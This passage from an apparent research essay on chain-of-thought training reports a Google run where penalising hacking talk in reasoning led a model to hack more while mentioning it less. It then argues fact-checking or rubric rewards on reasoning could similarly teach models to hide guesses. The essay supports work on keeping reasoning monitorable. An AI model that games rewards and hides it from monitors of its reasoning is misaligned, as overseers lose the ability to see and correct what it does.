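Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case of this at Google. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, language about hacking became 61% less common in the chains of thought, while features of the solutions that are typical of hacking became 26% more common.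 The share of hacks that the model hid by not mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the chain would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the chains would have concluded that hacking had become slightly less common. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

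This is one small run, and it involved hacking, not false claims about the world. Rewarding true statements also differs from penalising admissions. But a model trained with a fact reward can respond in the same two ways. If it loses reward for writing that Le Fanu wrote *Dracula*, it can learn to recall Stoker, or it can stop naming an author and still answer "Ireland" from association. Either change raises the chain's measured accuracy. The same concern applies to rubric rewards and to rewards for causal importance or sufficiency, because they also score the chain.

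How a reward treats unsupported sentences may matter a great deal. Under Li and Ng's scoring, an honest "I'm not sure, so I'm guessing" should count as neutral and score 0. Nie and colleagues give −1 to any sentence the passage doesn't support, which could include that one. A model trained this way might learn to present its guesses as conclusions, and readers would lose one of the few visible signs that the model didn't infer its answer.

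Developers can reduce the pressure on the chain by scoring only the answer, penalising wrong guesses, and using fact checks of the chain only for evaluation. They give up the chance to correct false steps directly, but the chain remains more useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Developers who do reward the chain need a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on its text, as Google had in the features of the solutions. For factual questions, they could use the paired sets described earlier. If a model makes fewer false claims after training but answers "Romania" to questions like the *Dracula* one just as often, the reward has probably improved its writing more than its inference.
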